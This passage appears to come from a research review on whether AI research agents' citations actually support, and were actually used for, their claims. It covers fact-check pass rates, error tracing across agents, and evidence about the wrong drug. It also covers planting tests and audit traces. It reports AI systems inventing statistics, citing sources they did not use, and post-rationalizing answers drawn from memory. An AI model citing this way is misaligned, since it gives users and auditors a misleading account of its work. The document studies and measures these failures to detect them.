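Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a cited report. Their program extracted each claim with its link and scored the pair on three points. It first recorded whether the link opened. A judge then read up to 5,000 characters of the linked page and decided whether it was about the same topic as the claim. Finally, a judge checked the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the page, and failed the citation if the page contradicted them, omitted them or left them uncertain.

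For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and between 81% and 96% of pages were on topic. Citations passed the fact check far less often, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links opened and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations passed. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

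The exact percentages are less certain. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If an agent meant the citation to cover only the final sentence, the earlier ones could count as failures. The researchers calibrated the fact-checking judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but report no agreement rate. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

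Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the agents could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, because the agent has to keep more sources apart while it writes. This is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more ambitious claims, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, so GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37% at 100 calls to 17% at 150, may partly be noise.

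Citation support also depends on how much of each source the model sees. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) ran a four-billion-parameter model on a laptop and had it write cited answers to 63 research questions. Each question came from a recent machine-learning paper, and the works that paper cited counted as the correct sources. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported, which Chaganti calls "faithfulness", rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Most of this improvement came from going from 400 characters to 800. Four hundred characters is only a few sentences, so the model probably had to guess what the rest of a paper contained. Support also rose, from 0.37 to the same 0.58, when Chaganti gave the model the correct sources instead of letting it search.

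Seeing more text did not help the agent find the right papers, and it cited about 40% of them at every setting. Chaganti multiplies this share by the support score to get "trustworthy coverage", which rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. The support score also leaves out sentences without a citation, which made up more than half of the agent's text. Under ALCE's recall, any of those sentences that needed a citation would lower the agent's score.

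These results are compatible with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found, because searching more gives a model more sources to confuse, while reading more of each source gives it better grounds for what it writes about that source. But the improvement was found in only one small model, over a narrow range, and Chaganti cites earlier work in which showing a model full pages instead of selected snippets made its citations worse.

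### Finding the agent that introduced an error

Many deep-research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher fetches and condenses pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. When a citation in the report fails, the developer needs to know which agent to fix. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing such errors and applies it to three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three on the open-source leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks.

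Their method compares each agent's output with the inputs that this agent received, instead of with the original web pages. For a given sentence, a judge (GPT-5 mini) works through these steps:

1. It extracts every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It discards passages that carried no citation when the agent received them. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
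3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these are not enough, the error is *insufficient citations*.

Suppose several agents handled the heating grant, and one of them wrote the letter from another's notes.

| Error | What it would look like in the letter |
|---|---|
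| Hallucination | The notes give an income of 2,610 euros and the letter states 2,710 |
| Uncited input reliance | The letter repeats a remark about her savings that had no source in the notes |
| Uncited output | The letter gives the income correctly but drops the citation to the payslip |
| Insufficient citations | The letter says that she is over the ceiling and cites only the payslip |

An agent passes this test if it accurately copies a false statement that came with a citation. To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues start from an unsupported sentence in the final report and check whether the orchestrator handled its inputs correctly. If it did, they test the agent that wrote the passage the orchestrator relied on. They continue backwards until an agent fails or they reach an original web page.

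To test how far the judge could be trusted, graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's verdict matched the final label 76% of the time, with a κ of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the students before arbitration. The method can compare agents across many sentences, but a verdict on any one sentence needs checking, since about a quarter of the verdicts differed from the final label.

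Each system attempted 20 tasks. Agents that condensed one document at a time rarely made mistakes. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the snippets it extracted from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences it wrote to summarise all the pages returned for a query. AI-Q's researcher, which consolidates several documents into notes, was wrong 70.8% of the time. The table shows the results for the orchestrators and the final reports.

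| System | Orchestrator sentences with a mistake | Citation recall of final report | Final-report errors traced to orchestrator | Final-report errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 30.9% | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 16.8% | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5% | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator made far fewer mistakes than its researcher but accounted for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method works backward from the report and stops at the first agent it finds that failed. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator would therefore not necessarily remove all of these errors, since some might also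 stem from an earlier fault.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. Most of AI-Q's and MS-Agent's were citation errors. MS-Agent, for example, tended to cite the internal numbers of its own notes instead of the web pages. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it, yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of report quality. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the errors differed because TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, while the other two use stronger models for the orchestrator, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

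They used the diagnosis to try two separate repairs to AI-Q on 50 English tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets from the pages those notes cited. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither repair noticeably changed the quality of the reports. The recall gains of about five points are encouraging but uncertain, because each recall estimate has a standard error of three to four points. With the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

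### Real evidence about the wrong drug or disease

A model that is told to cite sources but isn't given any may cite irrelevant ones. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) instructed three models to give an identifier from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different identifiers, of which 78.9% belonged to papers from unrelated fields and 15.3% were clinically relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 did worse, with about 12% and 10% relevant. A clinician who looks up one of these identifiers will often find a real paper and may not notice that it concerns a different disease.

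A model that retrieves real documents can still attribute their contents to the wrong subject. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied clinical systems that answer a question about one drug with trial evidence about another. Under the most adversarial test conditions, the 13 models did this in 8% to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical training did it in up to 86.7% of cases, so that training did not protect against the error. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattribution disappeared, but the models invented claims instead.

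According to Caruzzo and colleagues, such an answer can pass every standard automatic check, because each claim comes from a real document. A trial of drug Y does not entail anything about drug X, but checkers probably miss the error because they split answers into separate claims. A sentence such as "median survival rose by four months" matches the cited trial once it is separated from the heading that names drug X. The heating letter would have the same fault if the agent cited another applicant's payslip for the words "monthly income was 2,610 euros". A checker can avoid this by restoring the subject to each claim before comparing it with the source. Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check of whether the evidence applies to the drug in question. It found 98.7% of the misattributions, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were misattributed.

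The rate was lower in a deployed system than under adversarial conditions, but across 740 drug-disease pairs, 7.8% of the system's answers still presented evidence about the wrong drug or disease. For recently approved drugs the rate was 13.6%, perhaps because less evidence has been published about them and the search returns papers on similar drugs instead.

A more basic difference between medical products and general chatbots has been whether their citations exist. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), clinicians reviewed answers from both. More than 40% of the citations from Claude and Gemini, and 25.5% of those from ChatGPT, could not be found on PubMed. None of the citations from OpenEvidence, a medical product, were invented. The chatbots tested are long out of date, and the comparison did not check for evidence attached to the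 wrong drug, which can happen even when every citation is real.

In law, a product's score for citation support would depend on whether the model judging it can recognise legal support. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on whether passages extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases were enough to support the outcome. In most set-ups the models reached only "fair" agreement with the expert (κ between 0.2 and 0.4), and even those values are unreliable because the comparison used just 30 documents. A model might do well at the easier task of checking whether a judgment contains a quoted sentence. But lawyers also cite cases for what they establish, and a developer would need lawyers to validate the model on that question before relying on its scores.

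### When every sentence is supported and the selection misleads

Suppose the applicant's file held three monthly payslips, for 2,610, 2,250 and 2,250 euros, and the scheme used their average, 2,370 euros. She would qualify, but a letter that cited only the highest payslip could still give an accurate source for each sentence. *Position* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical answers have this problem too. An answer can draw accurately on its sources and still give a patient a different impression than she would get from reading them.

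Research agents are particularly prone to bias in the evidence they gather, because what they read first affects what they look for next. An early study in favour of a treatment may lead the agent to search for similar studies, open the favourable ones and stop before it finds the others. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this bias. For each question, a set of documents called the *candidate pool* is fixed in advance as the available evidence. Each document has a score between −1 and 1 for which side it supports and how strongly, and the average over the pool is the target. The *Opened Mean* is the average over only the documents the agent read.

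Their correction, called CESS, uses two kinds of information. A separate model predicts the score of every document in the pool before the search begins. The system also logs the probability with which the agent chose each document it opened, and the probability that its search would last that long. The basic estimate is

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*).

Here *m̄* is the average prediction over the pool of *N* documents, and *K* is the maximum number of search rounds. The sum runs over the documents the agent opened. For each one, *Y* is the actual score, *m* is the predicted score, *p* is the probability of choosing that document, and *s* is the probability of reaching the round in which the agent opened it. Dividing by *p* gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open.

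Suppose a pool has four studies, two scoring 1 and two scoring −1, so the target is 0. The agent opens one study, choosing each favourable study with probability 0.4 and each unfavourable one with probability 0.1. On average the Opened Mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which makes balanced evidence look favourable. If the model predicts 0 for every study, the estimate is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 when the agent opens a favourable study and −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5 when it opens an unfavourable one. The average estimate is then 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which matches the target.

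The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single search, and −2.5 is not a possible score. CESS therefore moves the estimate partway back towards the average prediction and cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1. This weakens the guarantee of being right on average but makes errors smaller in short searches.

If the agent had no chance of opening some documents, CESS reports an interval instead. For example, if the agent could never open 20% of the pool and the rest average 0.3, the target lies between 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44.

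Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 200 medical questions from MS2, a benchmark built from systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. They also changed the order of the same studies in the search results, placing either the supporting or the opposing ones first. In a second test, they ran a public research agent on 36 disputed claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. They replaced only the agent's search tool and based the main analysis on the first two documents the agent opened. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the target, and "effect of order" is how far the estimate moved when the order changed.

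| Estimate | MS2: error | MS2: effect of order | Public agent: error | Public agent: effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on MS2 and by 60.1% with the public agent. With the public agent, though, predicting every document's score and ignoring the search did almost as well as CESS. On MS2, prediction alone was worse than averaging what the agent had read, so what the search found contributed more there. The corrected estimate put the evidence on the wrong side, or wrongly called it neutral or one-sided, in 31% of the public agent's runs, compared with 49% for the Opened Mean.

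The correction does not measure how much the agent's search method affected what it read. Suppose one search puts supporting studies first and another puts opposing studies first. If CESS works, it moves both results towards the same target, so they end up nearly equal even though the two agents read very different evidence. To measure the effect of the search, an investigator has to change the search and rerun it. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs, varying how the agent chose documents and when it stopped. Differences between CESS estimates had rank correlations of only 0.24 and 0.27 with the measured effects of the agent's choices.

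An ordinary research agent does not log the probability of every choice, and the open web has no fixed pool of candidate sources. The target gives small and large trials equal weight unless someone sets other weights beforehand. More seriously, the pool can be one-sided before any agent searches it. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the first version of a system for summarising clinical trials looked up drug names in an index of PubMed papers. It found no papers for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, two major cancer drugs, because the index ended in 2020 and missed many variants of drug names. If an auditor had used that index as the candidate pool, CESS could not have revealed that the evidence on these drugs was missing.

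## Whether the agent used the source it cites

A language model learns many facts in training, so an agent can sometimes answer a question without using the documents it retrieved. If one of those documents agrees with the answer, the agent can still cite it, and the citation will pass a check of whether the source supports the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which identifies a source that supports an output, from *contributive* attribution, which identifies a source that helped produce it.

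### Three conditions for a faithful citation

The definition of citation faithfulness that later experiments build on comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those that the system retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the claim.
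3. The document causally affected the claim.

They distinguish the claim from the *statement*, the few words that carry the citation. In "The Emperor Penguin is the tallest penguin in the world", the claim is the whole sentence, but the statement might be just the word "tallest", with the citation after it. A document can contain the statement without supporting the claim.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two documents. The first says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the second says that Berlin has the best nightlife. One model might take the answer from the first document and cite it. Another might answer "Berlin" from memory, using what training stored in its parameters, and then cite the first document because it agrees. Both give the same sentence with the same citation, but only the first model's citation is faithful.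 The second model's citation is a post-rationalization that happens to be correct. A third model might answer from memory and cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". Checking whether the cited document supports the answer would catch the third model but not the second.

Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the documents could not have affected the answer. Prompting a model to cite while it writes makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

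Whether a citation is faithful also depends on the claim it supports. In the heating case, only the payslip contains the figure of 2,610 euros, and the model cannot have learned it in training. The payslip is therefore a faithful source for the applicant's income, even if the old case note alone made the agent refuse the grant. It would then be unfaithful only as a source for the reason for the refusal. Experiments on citation faithfulness have mostly tested factual statements like the one about her income. An agent could do well on them and still send letters that misstate the reasons for its decisions.

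### Does use matter once a claim has support?

One objection to asking whether the agent used its source is that a verified claim is true however the agent reached it. A mathematical proof is valid however the mathematician found it, and the heating applicant earns too much whether or not the agent relied on the note. For that one claim the objection is right, and the caseworker only needs to know that the source supports it.

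The objection is weaker when someone wants to predict how the agent will decide the next application. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In the proposed test, an observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts its output on a slightly different question. The heating letter could fail this test even though every sentence in it has support, because it doesn't indicate that the note might matter in the next case.

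The objection also assumes that somebody verifies the claim, and officials can usually check only a sample. Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications, and 1,000 of the files contain an old note recommending refusal, but 50 of those 1,000 applicants now qualify. The agent refuses anyone who earns too much and anyone with a note, so it wrongly refuses these 50. If an official checks 100 random letters for support, there is about a 60% chance that she picks none of the 50 and finds nothing wrong. But her sample will almost certainly include several files with notes, mostly from people who earn too much. If she reruns one of these with the income lowered to 2,310 euros, the agent still refuses, which reveals the fault even though the agent decided the original case correctly.

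Whether the agent used its source matters in a different way when sources disagree. Four retrieved documents might give one dose for a drug and a fifth another. A model that already had the fifth document's dose in its memory could state that dose and cite only that document. The document supports the claim, but the model chose it because it agreed, so the citation should add little to a reader's confidence. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, say more generally that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That goes too far, since the payslip confirms the applicant's income whether or not the agent used it. But the worry is fair when the reader cannot see which documents the model passed over.

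Wallat and colleagues argue that if readers knew a model had used the documents it cites, they could judge an unchecked answer by how credible those documents are, without having to trust the model's memory. The answer could still be false. In one test, Abbas and colleagues changed a date in the retrieved passages, and a model then made the absurd claim, with a faithful citation, that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967.

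Even faithful citations would not show everything that influenced the output. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a single worked example in which one cited document had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output.

### The planting test

Nobody can see from an answer alone whether its citations are faithful, so Wallat and colleagues looked for conditions that any faithful citation should meet. One is that changing the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least how the model arrives at it. Another is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. They tested the second condition with what later work calls a planting test:

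1. The model answers a question from retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited statement, usually about four tokens (words or pieces of words), and paste it at the end of a document that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document in front of it.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same statement.

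For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. The researchers then took an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, pasted "Carl Weathers" at the end and added it to the other documents. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon article as a third source.

The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and was trained by Cohere specifically to give answers with sources. It answered 1,444 questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers planted statements in three kinds of document: random documents retrieved for other questions, documents the model had marked as relevant but never cited, and documents it had cited for a different statement.

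| Where the researchers planted the statement | Trials | Original statement reappeared | Model cited the planted document | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited document | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Document cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates cover only trials where the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues discarded the other trials because a changed answer may come from different processing, which would make its citations hard to compare with the earlier ones.

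This interpretation assumes that the planted documents don't support the claim. The Nixon article clearly doesn't, but an article about the *Rocky* films with "Carl Weathers" at the end might look like real evidence. To check, the researchers took the cases where the model had cited a planted document and gave it only that document. The model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had one or all of the documents it had originally cited. Most planted documents therefore probably didn't contain the claim. But the researchers had expected a figure near zero for the planted documents and a higher one for the originals. They did not run the model without any documents, so it's unclear how many of these answers came from memory.

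### What happens without the planted words

Changing a document might alter a model's citations even if nobody plants anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control to the test. They measure the effect of planting as

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | same context, no words planted),

where P is the share of cases. Take passages from unrelated questions, which they swapped into the context. On one dataset the model cited such a passage in 37 of 433 cases with planted words and in 4 of 433 without them, so the effect is 33/433, or 7.6 percentage points.

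The main measure uses a passage that the system retrieved for the question but the model did not cite. The control rate for this measure is always zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, so it again leaves the passage uncited. For the swapped-in passages, the control rate had to be measured, and it was 0.2% across all models (17 of 7,625 cases).

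The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When citations anywhere in the answer count, the rate with planted words is 79% to 90%. This does not show that the planted words led the model to cite the passages, because the researchers chose passages that it was already citing, so the rate without the words is 100%. Counting only citations for the claim in question gives effects of 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the same statement, so the 55% they reported does not have the flaw of including citations for other sentences.

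Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They gave it five passages per question and told it to answer only from these, with exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. From a sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters in total and planted them in a passage. The model cited that passage in 14.0% of cases on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web text other than Wikipedia and has longer answers than the other three datasets, which use Wikipedia, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

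In one case the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited only that summary, although the Ledger article was still among the five passages.

Khan and Bhuyan found that when somebody plants words elsewhere, about one citation in seven moves on Wikipedia-based questions, and closer to one in eleven on QAMPARI. They conclude from the first figure that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful. But the model's original citation of the Ledger article may well have been faithful, and a citation that doesn't move may still accompany an answer from memory. The rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than the rate they measured.

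They also acknowledge that a model citing the cartoon summary might simply have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer from the passages and the summary, after planting, contained the words of the answer. They did not check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It explains why the model might accept the summary as a source, but not why it would prefer the summary to an article that supports the whole claim. On either reading, the model's choice of citation depended more on a passage's wording than on its meaning.

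Neither interpretation requires the answer to have come from memory. The model could have read the name in the Ledger article both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. The planting test is good evidence that a model's citations can fail to match the evidence it used, but weaker evidence of post-rationalization in the strict sense, in which the model settles on an answer first and then finds a source for it.

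### Does training for correct answers help?

Many search agents now learn through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check rewards the model, usually for a correct final answer. Learning to find better answers might also teach an agent to read its sources more closely and cite them more honestly. Khan and Bhuyan compared three such agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three were trained from. The table shows how often each of the four models followed words planted in a passage it had retrieved but not cited.

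| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any dataset. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers planted words in unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

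There was no improvement because none of the three rewards depends on whether the agent used the passage it cites beside a sentence. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test as a penalty during training.

Their conclusion that RLVR does not change citation faithfulness is somewhat stronger than the data support. By their own estimate, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On NQ, a fall of 7 points would halve the base rate of 14.0%, and smaller improvements could easily have been missed. The interval for Search-R1 on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, so it could not have fallen by 7 points.

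The test also differed from the agents' training, in which they learned to search over several rounds. Here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Giving every model the same evidence made the comparison fair, but it excluded any benefit from choosing what to read. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The researchers also had no version of the model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they could not isolate the effect of RLVR.

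### Why 57% is not a general rate

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of three results and comes from a test designed to draw out the behaviour, so it should not be read as a rate for citations in general. Ordinary documents rarely end with a phrase copied from the model's own answer, as the test documents did. The figure also excludes trials in which the original statement did not reappear. With those trials included, the 273 unfaithful cases are 39% of the 702 trials in that condition. Khan and Bhuyan criticise excluding trials this way, because the same words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody has planted them.

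The citation rules probably matter too. Command R+ could attach several documents to one statement and cited three of its five documents on average, so it could add a planted document without dropping another, as it did with the Nixon article. Qwen2.5 had to choose one passage for each sentence. This difference in rules may explain much of the gap between 57% and the 3% to 15% that Khan and Bhuyan found in the same condition, but the models, questions and scoring also differ.

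Abbas and colleagues tried to measure more directly how often an answer comes from memory. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original. This comes close to the first of Wallat and colleagues' two conditions, which they had left for future work.

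The researchers ran the test on 800 questions with each of six open models. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Even when a model had a fact in memory, it usually answered from the passages instead. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it gave the false value for 191 of these after seeing the edited passages.

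The models with 3 billion parameters or more attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for their other claims, so readers can't tell where a claim came from by whether it has a citation. Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic entailment checks did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory. The edited passages in this experiment contradicted those claims, so the checks failed to detect a visible mismatch. This doesn't fit the explanation Abbas and colleagues give, that a model answering from memory selects a passage that agrees with it. The result shows that the checks are weak, but it doesn't test the case of the second Berlin model, where the document does support the claim.

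Even these lower rates depend on details of the test. The first version left the original value in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", where a model could read it. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model that rejects an impossible date is behaving sensibly, and that it may have used the passage for everything else. In about a quarter of its cases, their largest Qwen model reported the false date and added that the source appeared to be mistaken. They counted these as claims from the passages.

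All of these results concern short factual answers from models released in 2024, or from agents trained on one of them. None of the figures can be used as the rate for a current agent that writes long reports, and the increase with model size in the Qwen family might not continue in much larger models.

### How one model decides whether to cite

Tests that compare inputs with outputs cannot show how a model comes to write a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used *activation patching* to look inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out which activations affect the model's behaviour, a researcher runs it on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the behaviour changes.

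Each pair of inputs contained the same question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one, the document was relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"). In the other, it was a distractor, a randomly chosen fact of the same form about something else. The instructions told the model to cite the document if it contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the word "Kampala", the model would therefore continue with either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. The researchers measured the difference *D* between the scores that the model gave these two continuations. The effect of a patch from the relevant run into the distractor run is

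effect = (*D* patched − *D* distractor) / (*D* relevant − *D* distractor).

Suppose *D* is 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one component's activations from the relevant run into the distractor run raises *D* from −2 to 0, the effect is (0 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.4, meaning that component alone restores 40% of the difference. Patching in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary. If it is, copying its activations from the distractor run into the relevant run should suppress the citation.

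No single component controlled whether the model cited. Disrupting certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one of them typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must be met at once before the model cites.

An important early signal was whether the document and the question named the same entity. Activations for "Uganda" in the document fed into those for "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet changing only the activations for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the entity as already mentioned in the document, and later layers use that mark.

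van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's internal representation of the answer, here "Kampala", at the moment of writing it. That representation was not among the most decisive influences. They suggest that the model may generate citations through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, a correct answer followed by a citation would not show that the model had taken the answer from the document.

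This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment does not establish it. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they cannot say how much the two processes share. They also report that signals from earlier layers come together at the position of the answer, which makes the processes less separate than the hypothesis suggests. The choice of documents also made entity matching likely to appear, since the relevant document named Uganda and the distractor generally named something else. Even a careful reader would notice that first. A document about Uganda that does not mention its capital would better test whether the model checks anything further.

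The researchers also tried to correct citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly omitted, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the most important components' outputs by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. When the researchers applied one setting to the whole dataset, strengthening the components increased correct citations but also slightly increased incorrect ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it distinguishes good sources from bad ones.

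The same adjustment helped a little on HotpotQA, a set of harder questions that require several documents. It raised the share of questions for which the model cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4% of 6,808. The score measures only whether the model named the right documents, so even a perfect result would not have shown that it used them.

The study covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and most of the analysis uses a single document and questions built on one template. Activation patching identifies which components matter but not how they pass information to one another. Van Dort and Heuss propose tracing the answer and the citation through the same model and comparing the two routes. This tracing requires access to the model's internals, which a city that rents a commercial model over the internet does not normally have.

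## Tracing a decision back to its evidence

Even without access to the model's internals, the city can investigate whether the old case note influenced the refusal of the heating grant. It can store a trace of every decision and rerun the agent from that trace.

### What a trace must hold

A useful trace lets an investigator put the agent back in the position it was in when it made the decision. The application file and the finished letter are not enough to do this.

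| What the city stores | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | A rerun may test a different model from the one that refused the grant |
| The full prompt, including the city's instructions | Nobody can tell whether the city told the agent to respect earlier recommendations |
| The full text of the retrieved documents, in order | Someone may have edited or deleted the note since |
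| Each tool call and its result | The population register may return something else today |
| The rules in force that day | An auditor may compare her income with next year's ceiling |
| What the caseworker saw before approving | Nobody can tell whether she had a chance to notice the note |

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a signed and timestamped file, called a *Minimal Explanation Packet*, to each decision. The packet summarises the agent's plan, including the options it rejected, and lists every tool call with its inputs, outputs and errors. It identifies each retrieved document and gives its hash, a short string computed from the document's contents, so that any edit changes the hash. The packet also records which policy rules the run triggered, any measured differences between groups of people, and an estimate of the energy used.

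Before the city sent the letter, software would also check that the packet had its signatures and that the hashes matched the trace. It would then check that the agent's actions agreed with its plan to at least a set degree, and that differences between groups stayed under a set limit. If any check failed, the software would alert a person and roll the decision back.

Raza and colleagues propose this in a survey and have not tested it on a deployed system. For the heating grant, it would usefully list the case note among the retrieved documents. But a hash can only confirm that a payslip someone produces later is the original, so the city could not use it to recover a payslip it had deleted. Their example packet also has no field for the model version or for what a human reviewer saw, so the city would have to add those. And if the agent writes the plan summary itself, the summary is only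 stated reasoning.

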